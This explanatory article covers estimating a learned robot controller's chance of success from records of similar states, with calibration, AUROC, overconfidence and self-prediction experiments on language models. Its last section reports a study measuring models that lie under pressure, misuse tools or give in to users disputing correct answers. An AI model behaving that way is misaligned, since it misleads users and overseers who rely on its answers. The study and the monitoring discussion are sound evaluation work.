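# Estimating how likely a learned controller is to succeed from its record on similar inputs

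## The quantity to be estimated and the terms it needs

A learned controller is a program that chooses a machine's actions from sensor readings, using behaviour learned from training data instead of hand-written rules. Robotics researchers usually call these programs policies, and most are neural networks. They steer cars, move robot arms and walk legged robots up stairs. Every such controller succeeds in some situations and fails in others. Developers tend to publish only the share of test attempts that succeeded, but whoever decides whether to let the machine go ahead needs the chance of success in its current situation. Robotics and safety engineering have methods for estimating that chance, and many start from the controller's record in similar situations.

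In a hypothetical example, a learned controller steers a delivery robot through doorways in an office building. It succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts, so its average success rate is 95%. Fifty of those attempts are at narrow doors in poor light, where it succeeds only 30 times, or 60%. At all the other doors it succeeds 920 times out of 950, or about 97%. The narrow, dim doorways account for 5% of the attempts and 40% of the failures.

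Suppose the robot reaches a narrow, dim doorway and can either try it or call a porter to take the parcel through. A call takes a minute of the porter's time and a failed attempt takes ten, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in ten. The average failure rate of 5% would favor trying every door, including this one, but the robot fails in 40% of its attempts at narrow, dim doors, so it should call the porter here. Over the 1,000 attempts, always trying takes 500 minutes of the porter's time. Calling the porter at the 50 narrow, dim doorways takes 350 minutes, made up of 50 for the calls and 300 for failures elsewhere. The average is correct, and it is the right figure for predicting how many parcels will get stuck in a month, but it is a poor guide to whether the robot should try a particular door.

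Real controllers show gaps this wide. Sun, Pong and Wang (2026), in *Collision-Free Is Not Enough*, trained a stair-climbing controller for a simulated robot with wheels on its legs. It passed 632 of 655 climbs, or 96.5%. Of the 23 failures, 17 were on the four staircases, out of fifteen, where the robot's route met the first step at a slant. In 378 further simulations, the team gave the robot a false reading of its position so that it arrived crooked or off to one side. It passed 98.7% of the time when its heading was off by less than 5°, and 32.7% when it was off by more than 25°.

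The chance of success can also drop in the middle of an attempt. In the robot-arm benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026), six controllers each succeeded in at least 85% of trials from the standard starting position. When trials began partway through the task, with the arm and objects left in an awkward arrangement by earlier movements, the best controller succeeded in 64.4%. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, distinguishes a controller's demonstrated capability from its reliability in use, where conditions vary and small errors compound.

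### Episodes, states and p(s)

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to a recorded outcome. For the delivery robot it is one approach to one doorway. The state, written s, is the situation of the controller and its surroundings at one moment, as far as anyone measures it: perhaps a door 74 cm wide, light of 20 lux and a robot standing 12° off square. The outcome Y is 1 if the robot gets through without harm and 0 otherwise. The success probability is

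p(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s),

the chance that this controller completes the task without harm, starting from s. The average success rate is the mean of p(s) over all the states the robot meets, each weighted by how often it comes up. With only two groups of doorways that is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.968, which gives back the 95%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) keeps the same two quantities apart in its notation, with one symbol for overall success and another for success given the state.

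Y also depends on the rule for what counts as success, and changing the rule can change the success rate substantially. Sun and colleagues scored the same 226 simulated runs under two rules. The success rate was 57.1% when the robot's centre had to pass within 20 cm of every goal, and 75.7% when its body only had to touch a disk of 25 cm radius. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the goal condition holds at any moment, even if the robot later undoes it.

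The words "as far as anyone measures it" matter because p(s) depends on which variables are measured. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, point out that if the state of a deterministic controller included every variable that affects the result, each state would lead to exactly one outcome. Then p(s) would always be 0 or 1. A value like 60% arises because the measurements leave things out, such as a stiff hinge or glare off a polished floor, so attempts at two doorways that look identical in the record can have different outcomes. The unmeasured variables may have a large effect. *Mulligan* (2026), on collecting training data for robots, cites a controller that fell from 13 successes in 20 to none in 8, from identical starting conditions, after an unrelated change to the laboratory.

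Conversely, a measured condition that looks important may hardly matter. The delivery robot example assumes that poor light hurts performance. In the simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026), controllers still succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts under 500-fold changes in light intensity. In a physical test, *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), dimming the room changed the results of each of four robot-arm controllers by at most one success in ten, although ten attempts per condition are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Tight spaces seem more likely to cause failures. In *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?* (2025), a laser-guided controller reached its goal in 40% of trials in a confined space and collided in the other 60%, while a camera-guided one reached it in 20%.

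### Failures with and without harm

Y = 0 covers two different events. O'Brien and colleagues define a task failure as an episode in which the controller neither completes the task nor causes harm, and a harmful failure as one in which it causes harm, whether or not it completes the task. A robot that stops in front of the narrow door and gives up has had a task failure. If it rams the door frame, the failure is harmful, even if the robot gets through with the parcel intact. Suppose 38 of its 50 failures were task failures and 12 were collisions, six of them at narrow, dim doors. Then 95.0% of all attempts are successes, 3.8% are task failures and 1.2% are harmful failures. At the narrow, dim doors, six in 50 attempts are harmful failures, or 12%, ten times the average.

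O'Brien and colleagues ran 100,000 tests of a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of the tests, with task failures in 4.18% and harmful failures (collisions) in 5.47%. The team uses these rates to build metrics for new conditions. All the task failures occurred when the obstacle moved very slowly, and all the collisions occurred when the goal was far away, so the two kinds of failure occurred in different regions of the state space.

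Sun and colleagues found a less clear pattern with a second controller, which had to climb onto a ledge. Over 2,925 attempts, the robot climbed in 56.8%, stalled harmlessly in 31.5% and fell in 11.8%. When it arrived within 10 cm and 10° of the right approach, it fell in 5.3% of attempts, against 12.3% otherwise. Its rate of successful climbs barely differed (61.8% against 56.3%, a gap that chance could explain). One state can therefore be far more dangerous than another with a similar chance of success, so an estimate of p(s) alone may miss what a safety engineer cares about most. Some benchmarks already score success and safety separately. For example, *PASS-VLN* (2026), which tests robots in narrow passages, reports the share of episodes that succeed, the share that avoid collision, and the share that do both.

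Operating conditions are the mix of situations that the controller meets in use, which may differ from the mix in testing. If the delivery robot moves to an old building where half the doorways are narrow and dim, its average success rate drops from 95% to 78% (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.968). Its controller is the same, and if width and light capture what matters, so is p(s) at every kind of door. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the automated driving standard ISO 34503 makes a related distinction, with one term for the conditions a vehicle will meet and another, the operational design domain, for those it can handle.

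### Ranking doorways and getting the probability right

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the doorways given 90% should end in success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) writes this for robot trials as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the stated confidence. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Because 95% of attempts in the building succeed, an estimate of 95% for every doorway is calibrated, but it is useless for telling one door from another.

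AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates failures from successes. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly drawn failed attempt as riskier than a randomly drawn successful one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 95% for every attempt produces only ties and gets 0.5. Suppose instead that the narrow, dim doors get 60% and all others get 96.8%. The score ranks a pair correctly when the failure comes from a narrow, dim door and the success from any other door, which happens in 0.40 × 0.968 = 38.7% of draws. Another 59.4% are ties, worth half, so the AUROC is 0.68. It is no higher because 30 of the 50 failures happened at ordinary doors, which all get the same 96.8%.

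The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An attempt given 90% adds 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. (Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles the figure.) Here are three ways of scoring the robot's 1,000 attempts:

| Estimate | Narrow, dim doors | Other doors | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for every door | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
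| Recorded rate of each group | 60% | 96.8% | 0.68 | 0.0411 |
| Same order, overstated | 92% | 99% | 0.68 | 0.0466 |

The estimate in the bottom row ranks the doorways correctly but gives badly wrong probabilities. These errors don't affect its AUROC, which, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. The porter would notice them, because with a threshold of 90% the robot would try every narrow, dim doorway and fail at two in five of them.

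The Brier score does register the error, but only faintly, and it still puts the overstated estimate ahead of the calibrated 95%. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, a medical statistics paper, warns of this kind of result and suggests assessing the two properties separately. A formula in *Calibration in Context* (2026) makes the trade visible:

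Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the Brier score for always predicting the average success rate, here 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The overstated estimate adds 0.00556 for miscalibration and subtracts 0.00645 for telling doors apart, so its score of 0.0466 is slightly better. Because failures are rare, all three Brier scores look excellent in isolation, and 0.0466 means little unless compared with 0.0475. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) makes that comparison for robot controllers, using a constant predictor as the baseline.

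In the same experiments, methods with lower Brier scores tended to have higher AUROC, so ranking and probability quality often improve together, but they don't have to. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimated from unfinished reasoning whether a language model would reach the right answer. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one of their methods cut the Brier score by 0.18 against a moving-average baseline, yet its AUROC was 0.11 below that of the best baseline. The term "calibration" is also used inconsistently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses it for a rank correlation between a robot's uncertainty and its success rate on each task, and the bottom row of the table would score well on that measure.

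### Where an estimate can come from and what it is for

At the narrow door, an estimate of p(s) could come from the controller, which may output a confidence along with its steering command. This confidence is a self-assessment, an estimate of correctness that a model produces about its own output without seeing the outcome. The estimate could also come from the performance record, the stored set of past states with the outcome that followed each, where the attempts most like this one show 30 successes in 50. Or engineers could train a second model, a failure predictor, on that record to score a doorway whose exact width and light have never come up before. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey, similarly distinguishes monitors that are part of the learned model from monitors that work independently of it.

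Whatever its source, the estimate helps decide whether to let the controller act, hand over to a person, or stop. A runtime monitor makes this decision by triggering a fallback when the risk is too high. Handing over takes up people's limited time. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests handing over by sending a robot's most uncertain cases to a supervisor and measuring how many cases the robot can keep while overall success stays within two percentage points of what the supervisor would achieve alone. The delivery robot can stop and wait in the corridor with its parcel, which fails the task but does no harm.

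## Why a controller's own confidence is not its success rate

Many neural networks output a number that looks like a probability, but this number doesn't measure the chance of success, and turning it into a success rate requires recorded outcomes. The controller is still the most convenient source for an estimate of p(s), because it runs at every doorway anyway and needs no stored attempts to produce the number.

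### Signals that a network provides

The most common signal is the output probability. A network that chooses among K options computes a score f for each one and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(k) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)].

A network that chooses among several options assigns each one a probability, and the largest is its confidence in its choice. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) call this the maximum class probability in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. OpenVLA, a robot-arm controller that works from camera images and written instructions, makes seven such choices at every step, one for each dimension of the arm's movement. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* takes the largest probability from each choice and averages the seven into one score. Many newer controllers generate continuous movements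 by a method called flow matching. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAConf* that these controllers don't naturally provide such probabilities.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Suppose two networks must choose between left and right. If each gives 50% to both options, their predictions agree and indicate that the case is ambiguous. If one gives 100% to left and the other 100% to right, the average is still 50–50, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

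A learned value is a prediction of the total reward the controller will collect from a given state onwards. If the reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise, the true value is p(s). *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* proves that predicting this value minimizes the expected Brier score at each step. But the value has to be learned from episodes with recorded rewards, so its accuracy is limited by how well those episodes cover the states the controller will face.

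Engineers can also put an error bar around the output. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes NASA software for an F-15 fighter whose neural network learns in flight to compensate for damage. From the network's weights and training history, the tool calculates a band that should contain the true value with 95% probability, assuming normally distributed errors. In simulation, the band widened when a control surface jammed, and confidence was very low when the damage brought the aircraft close to its stability limit. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues on the same project, leaves the pilot to decide how to use this information. Unlike most learned controllers in use, the F-15 network had a steady supply of measured errors,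 from the gap between the aircraft's intended and actual motion.

### Pomerleau's driving network

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) uses a network's reconstruction error to judge when the network can be trusted to steer a vehicle. Reconstruction error is the difference between the network's input and a copy that the network rebuilds from its internal activity. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through a small layer of hidden units and produced a steering direction on 30 output units. Pomerleau added 960 more outputs, one per pixel, to rebuild the image. A person drove for about three minutes along a quarter to half a mile of road while the network learned from several hundred images to steer as the person did and to reproduce each image.

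On a new road, the system computed the correlation ρ between the pixels of the actual image I and the rebuilt image R:

ρ(I, R) = [mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)] / (σ_I σ_R),

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. The reconstruction error was 1 − ρ. Pomerleau chose correlation because it ignores changes in overall brightness and contrast, which occur on familiar roads too.

The test road was a quarter of a mile long and changed from a one-lane path into a two-lane street. Pomerleau measured steering error as the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's. Steering error and reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane street, neither of which resembled the training road, the reconstructed image looked much less like the original and the network steered wrongly. Both errors rose as the vehicle left familiar road, which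 probably explains part of the correlation. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that reconstruction error can identify steering errors on familiar road.

The vehicle slowed down when reconstruction was poor, and it used a sharp rise in the reconstruction error to confirm that it had reached an intersection marked on its map. The system could also run several networks at once, each trained for a different kind of road, and steer with whichever one reconstructed the image best. This let it drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

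Pomerleau attributed the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations, which together kept the network from encoding arbitrary images. An example with a two-pixel camera shows why both matter. Suppose the two pixels are equal in every training image. A network with one hidden unit can store their average and output it twice. It reconstructs the unfamiliar image (0.2, 0.8) as (0.5, 0.5), which is a clear error, but it reconstructs (50, 50) perfectly, even though that image is far brighter than any in training. With two hidden units, the network can copy every image, including unfamiliar ones.

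Large networks have far more capacity and train on far more varied scenes. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025), Bouman and Heskes warn against assuming that unfamiliar inputs are harder to reconstruct. According to the summary in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), they found that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies accurately by interpolating between groups of normal examples or extrapolating beyond them. Even a perfect measure of familiarity would miss some failures, such as those of the delivery robot at ordinary doors.

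### Confidence far from the training data

Training adjusts a network's probabilities to fit the correct answers on the training examples. For inputs unlike those examples, the probabilities are whatever the network's formula happens to produce. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) analyzed this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0.

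Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. Since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one region for good. For a network that labels doorways "clear" or "blocked", the scores there are

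f₁(αx) = α(v₁·x) + a₁ and f₂(αx) = α(v₂·x) + a₂,

where the vectors v and the numbers a are constant throughout the region. Putting these into the softmax formula gives

P(clear) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αd + b))), with d = (v₁ − v₂)·x and b = a₁ − a₂.

If d is positive, the exponential shrinks to 0 as α grows, and the confidence in "clear" approaches 1. If d is negative, the confidence in "blocked" approaches 1 instead. Neither happens when d = 0, but almost no input has d = 0 as long as v₁ and v₂ differ. With d = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the confidence in "clear" is 65% at α = 1, 90% at α = 5, 98.5% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. Dividing the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, delays this rise but doesn't prevent it.

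Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but camera pixel values are bounded. Even when the team clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them.

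Strange inputs don't always get high confidence, though. The digit network's confidence averaged 46% on smoothed noise that hadn't been enlarged and 99% on real digits, so confidence separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). For a network trained on 100 kinds of object, the AUROC was only 0.67. The problem also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from distances to training examples, split their confidence almost evenly between the classes when an input is far enough from the data.

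Ensembles don't reliably solve the problem, although models that fit the same data can disagree on inputs unlike it. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015), in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, found that classifiers that average over many possible models tend to give more appropriate uncertainty estimates than those that settle on one. But separately trained neural networks may hardly disagree. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members computed nearly the same function and agreed even on shifted data where their errors grew. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that the disagreement between whole ensembles vanishes as each one gets larger. More training data can have a similar effect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gave a classifier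 more and more examples of three familiar classes. The uncertainty about its weights shrank, and it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### When a misreading also feeds the confidence

A controller's layers compute features z = e(x) from the sensor readings x, as an internal description of the input. The action g(z) and the confidence c(z) both depend only on these features, so two inputs that produce the same z get the same action and the same confidence.

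Suppose the delivery robot comes to a shut glass door. The camera image contains a faint reflection, but the training data had no glass doors, so the network never learned to encode reflections. The features it computes match those of an open doorway. The controller therefore reports the same confidence as it would at an open doorway, and the robot drives into the glass.

A network can give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that it makes detecting unfamiliar inputs from high-level features impossible. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A score based on distance from the familiar features detected the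 dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped.

To see whether a better score might help, the team also trained a detector directly on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that a real monitor would not have. Even this detector could not separate the two cleanly on difficult image sets. Larger networks reduced the overlap slowly, and with the largest, which had learned from internet-scale data, the detector's AUROC was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

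Narrow training can make the overlap worse. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help distinguish one disease from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network which keeps only what its task requires will discard that information. Real networks compress less thoroughly than the proof assumes, but in a test with classifiers trained on medical images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. Pomerleau's narrow training had the opposite effect, presumably because his network had to rebuild the whole image and so couldn't keep only what steering required.

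A separate network with different training may retain information that the controller discards. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a network pretrained on varied images wrongly accepted only 0.9% of images from outside the training domain. But it accepted 79.7% of images of unfamiliar classes from inside the domain, where the differences are subtler.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Now suppose the glass is so clean that it leaves no trace in the image. In building A, 97 of every 100 doorways that look open are open. In building B, only 40 are, and the other 60 have glass doors. The robot tries to drive through all of them, so it succeeds 97% of the time in A and 40% in B.

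The images and the network's weights are the same in both buildings, so any score computed from them must be the same too. A score of 97% is right in A and 57 points too high in B. The best compromise, 68.5%, is off by 28.5 points in both. In general, if the success probabilities are p_A and p_B, any single score is off by at least |p_A − p_B|/2 in at least one building. A larger network or a better formula can't lower this minimum error, but an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass could, because it would make the inputs differ.

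Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy under new conditions. Suppose an engineer knows how often each input occurs with each right answer in the old conditions, and how often each input occurs in the new ones. Without further assumptions, the engineer can determine the classifier's new accuracy only if this information also determines how the right answers depend on the inputs in the new conditions. It usually doesn't, because that relationship can change without any visible change in the inputs.

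They illustrate the result with two kinds of change that produce identical inputs but different error rates. Here is a version with doors. In the old building, 500 doors are open and 500 are shut. Of the open ones, 450 look clear to the camera and 50 look murky; of the shut ones, 100 look clear and 400 look murky. A classifier that calls clear-looking doors open and murky ones shut makes 150 errors in 1,000. In a new building, 760 of 1,000 doors look clear. That could happen in two ways:

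| What changed | What stayed the same | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 doors are now open (label shift) | How open and shut doors look | 120 |
| More doors look clear (covariate shift) | How often a clear or murky look means open | 165 |

The classifier has improved under one explanation and deteriorated under the other, and the camera images can't show which is true.

Estimates made without new outcomes can still work well when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that, on old data with known answers, the share of cases below it equals the error rate. They then predict that the error rate on new data will equal the share of new cases below the same threshold. In their tests, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they note that it must fail for some kinds of change in the data.

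An outside assessor that sees only the camera images, whether a second network or a person, also cannot give different estimates for buildings A and B. A record of outcomes can distinguish them, since after ten attempts in B it would contain about six collisions. But the record covers only doors that the robot has already tried. Using it at the next door means assuming that similar states have similar outcomes and that the earlier attempts were made under conditions like the present ones. A record from building A would be as misleading in B as the controller's confidence.

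### One action and a whole episode

Even a perfectly calibrated action probability isn't the chance that an episode will succeed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* gives a two-step example in which the controller earns its reward at the start, then chooses between two actions that don't affect the outcome. It gives each action a probability of 0.5, yet success is certain. Similarly, if the people who demonstrated a task to a robot arm opened and closed its empty gripper at random as the arm moved, the controller will be uncertain about a movement that doesn't affect success.

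High confidence can mislead too. If each of 130 actions independently has a 0.99 probability of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%. The chance of success could be higher if the robot can recover from mistakes, or lower if the remaining steps are harder. After a bottle falls over, the robot may be unable to finish the task, but the controller can still be confident in its next movement. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found a related pattern in simulated tasks, where the gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts tended to be widest about halfway through and closed again near the end.

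*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA from 100 starting arrangements in a simulator, and OpenVLA succeeded in 58. At each step, Godwin took the lowest of the seven action probabilities and averaged these values over the attempt so far. This score predicted failure slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45.

### Fitting the signals to outcomes

Internal signals may still be useful, because a network's probabilities or features may differ when it is about to fail, and recorded outcomes can show which differences predict failure. The simplest method, Platt scaling, replaces a confidence c with 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ac + B))) and chooses A and B to fit the outcomes of past attempts. This can correct overconfidence, but when A is positive it ranks attempts in the same order as before, so OpenVLA's AUROC would stay at 0.45.

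Improving the ranking takes more than rescaling. Godwin paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task and trained OpenVLA to be more confident in the successful ones. The score's AUROC, calculated as before, rose to 0.73. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, which could be chance, but retraining a controller can change the success rate that its confidence is supposed to predict. Training a separate predictor avoids this because it leaves the controller unchanged. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* trained one on sequences of action probabilities and the outcomes that followed. This predictor matched or beat an established failure detector that had access to the controller's internal features. Corbière and colleagues similarly trained an add-on network to predict the probability that an image classifier gives to the correct answer, which is usually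 low when the classifier is wrong.

For controllers without action probabilities, Huang and colleagues first measure how familiar a situation is. They assign a random list of +1s and −1s to every step of every successful demonstration, and train a small network to predict that list from the controller's features. Because the lists are random, the best prediction for a situation that occurs n times is the average of its n lists, whose expected mean square is 1/n. A small mean square therefore indicates a familiar situation. They then turn this score into a probability using Platt scaling on labelled successes and failures.

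Their method assumes that, of two situations at the same stage of a task, the one more typical of successful attempts has at least as high a chance of success. This seems reasonable for a gripper closing around a cup, but it fails at the clean glass door, which looks just like the doorways where the robot has always succeeded.

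## Experiments on whether models can predict their own correctness

The cleanest tests of self-knowledge use language models, because researchers can ask a language model the same question about itself and about another model. They can't ask a network that turns camera images into steering commands how well a different network would steer. If a model has privileged knowledge, meaning information about its own chances of success that an outsider can't get, it should predict its own successes better than an equally capable outsider does.

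Some of this carries over to controllers. OpenVLA generates movements one token at a time, much as a language model generates words, and neither is normally trained to estimate its own success. Other parts may not carry over. An exam question has a fixed answer that an outside model may know, whereas a robot's success depends on what happens after it acts. Unlike steering networks, language models have also trained on a lot of text about AI, which may help them guess how AI systems behave in general.

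### Judging one's own answers and another model's

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two measures that most later work uses. To measure P(True), researchers show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. To measure P(IK), short for "probability that I know", they show it only the question. The models predicted their own correctness fairly well, but this alone doesn't show that they have privileged knowledge of themselves, because an outside predictor might do just as well.

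Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether models can predict their own correctness, using two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Each model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and another model with access to the correct answers graded them. The team then trained each model to predict which answers were correct, once on about 10,000 of its own graded answers and once on about 10,000 of the other model's. They tested the predictions on about 3,500 further answers.

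| Answers by | Predictor | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | AUROC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 80.7% | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.4% | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.6% | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 84.4% | 0.784 | 0.732 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it gets 83.5% of MMLU right, against Llama's 78.3%), which lets it recognize wrong answers more often. When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen's lead on Llama's answers almost disappeared. Both were right about 78% of the time, but always predicting that Llama succeeds would score the same, so accuracy is a poor measure of predictive skill in this version of the test. Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Qwen's own correctness,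 but since it was also at least as good at predicting Llama's, general ability explains the pattern better than self-knowledge.

Differences in ability can be much larger than this. Gemma3-4B predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy, while the larger Gemma3-27B predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with 83.1% accuracy. Among five untrained models, Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the correctness of every model, and its AUROC was lowest on its own answers, so training was not masking self-knowledge that the models already had.

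The team next trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. This pooled version predicted whether answers were correct with an average accuracy of 82.9%, against 80.7% for versions trained on a single model's answers. Even on Qwen3-8B's answers, it was more accurate than the version trained only on those (83.4% against 81.4%). The pooled version saw eight times as many examples as each of the others, which may account for part of the gain. It was also far better at picking out Llama3-70B's errors than that much larger model's own untrained P(True), with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584.

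A record of past cases can also improve predictions of correctness without any training. For each new answer by Gemma3-27B, researchers looked up the five most similar past cases and put them, with their outcomes, into the prompt of Qwen3-32B. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796, but the same method didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

When the team moved the pooled predictor from MMLU to the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but it was less well calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating the pooled predictor on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its error to 0.031.

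### Questions on which models disagree

Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions right, which could hide a model's privileged knowledge of its own correctness. If Llama and Gemma usually succeed on the same questions, a signal that predicts Gemma's success will also predict Llama's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged knowledge on the questions where one model succeeds and the other fails.

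The experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features. Each probe predicted whether a target model would answer a question correctly, based on features computed from the question alone. A self-probe used the target's own features, and an external probe used another model's. The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

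On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe was slightly ahead on factual questions, but Gemma's features were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the factual questions where their results differed, self-probes beat external probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on the problems where the models' results differed.

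The advantage on factual questions was small. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, Gemma's self-probe led the best external probe by 0.034 AUROC on the disputed TriviaQA questions, closing 6.8% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the external one, so both were close to guessing. Testing only on disputed questions also puts the external probe at a disadvantage, because on those questions any sign that the outside model will succeed is a sign that the target will fail. The result is good evidence that some privileged information exists about factual recall, but the full test sets better indicate the practical value of that information, which is close to zero.

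The gap was absent in the networks' early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether a particular model has retrieved a fact, whereas any model that reads a mathematics problem can detect its difficulty. It isn't clear which of these a controller's failures resemble. A narrow doorway is hard for most robots, but a weakness caused by missing training data is specific to one controller.

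### Predicting behavior from a record

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine language models to predict their own behavior, testing three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behavior such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Each evaluation had several conditions. For disputed answers, the conditions were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned correct answers in each subject. They scored each set of predictions by its linear correlation with the measured rates.

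| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

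The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's history than the model itself did (the 95% interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.19). This may be because Claude Sonnet 4 was better at reading data than some of the smaller models. But models also did no better with their own history than with another model's, which is hard to explain if they have useful private information to add, and the best predictor in the table did not consult the model.

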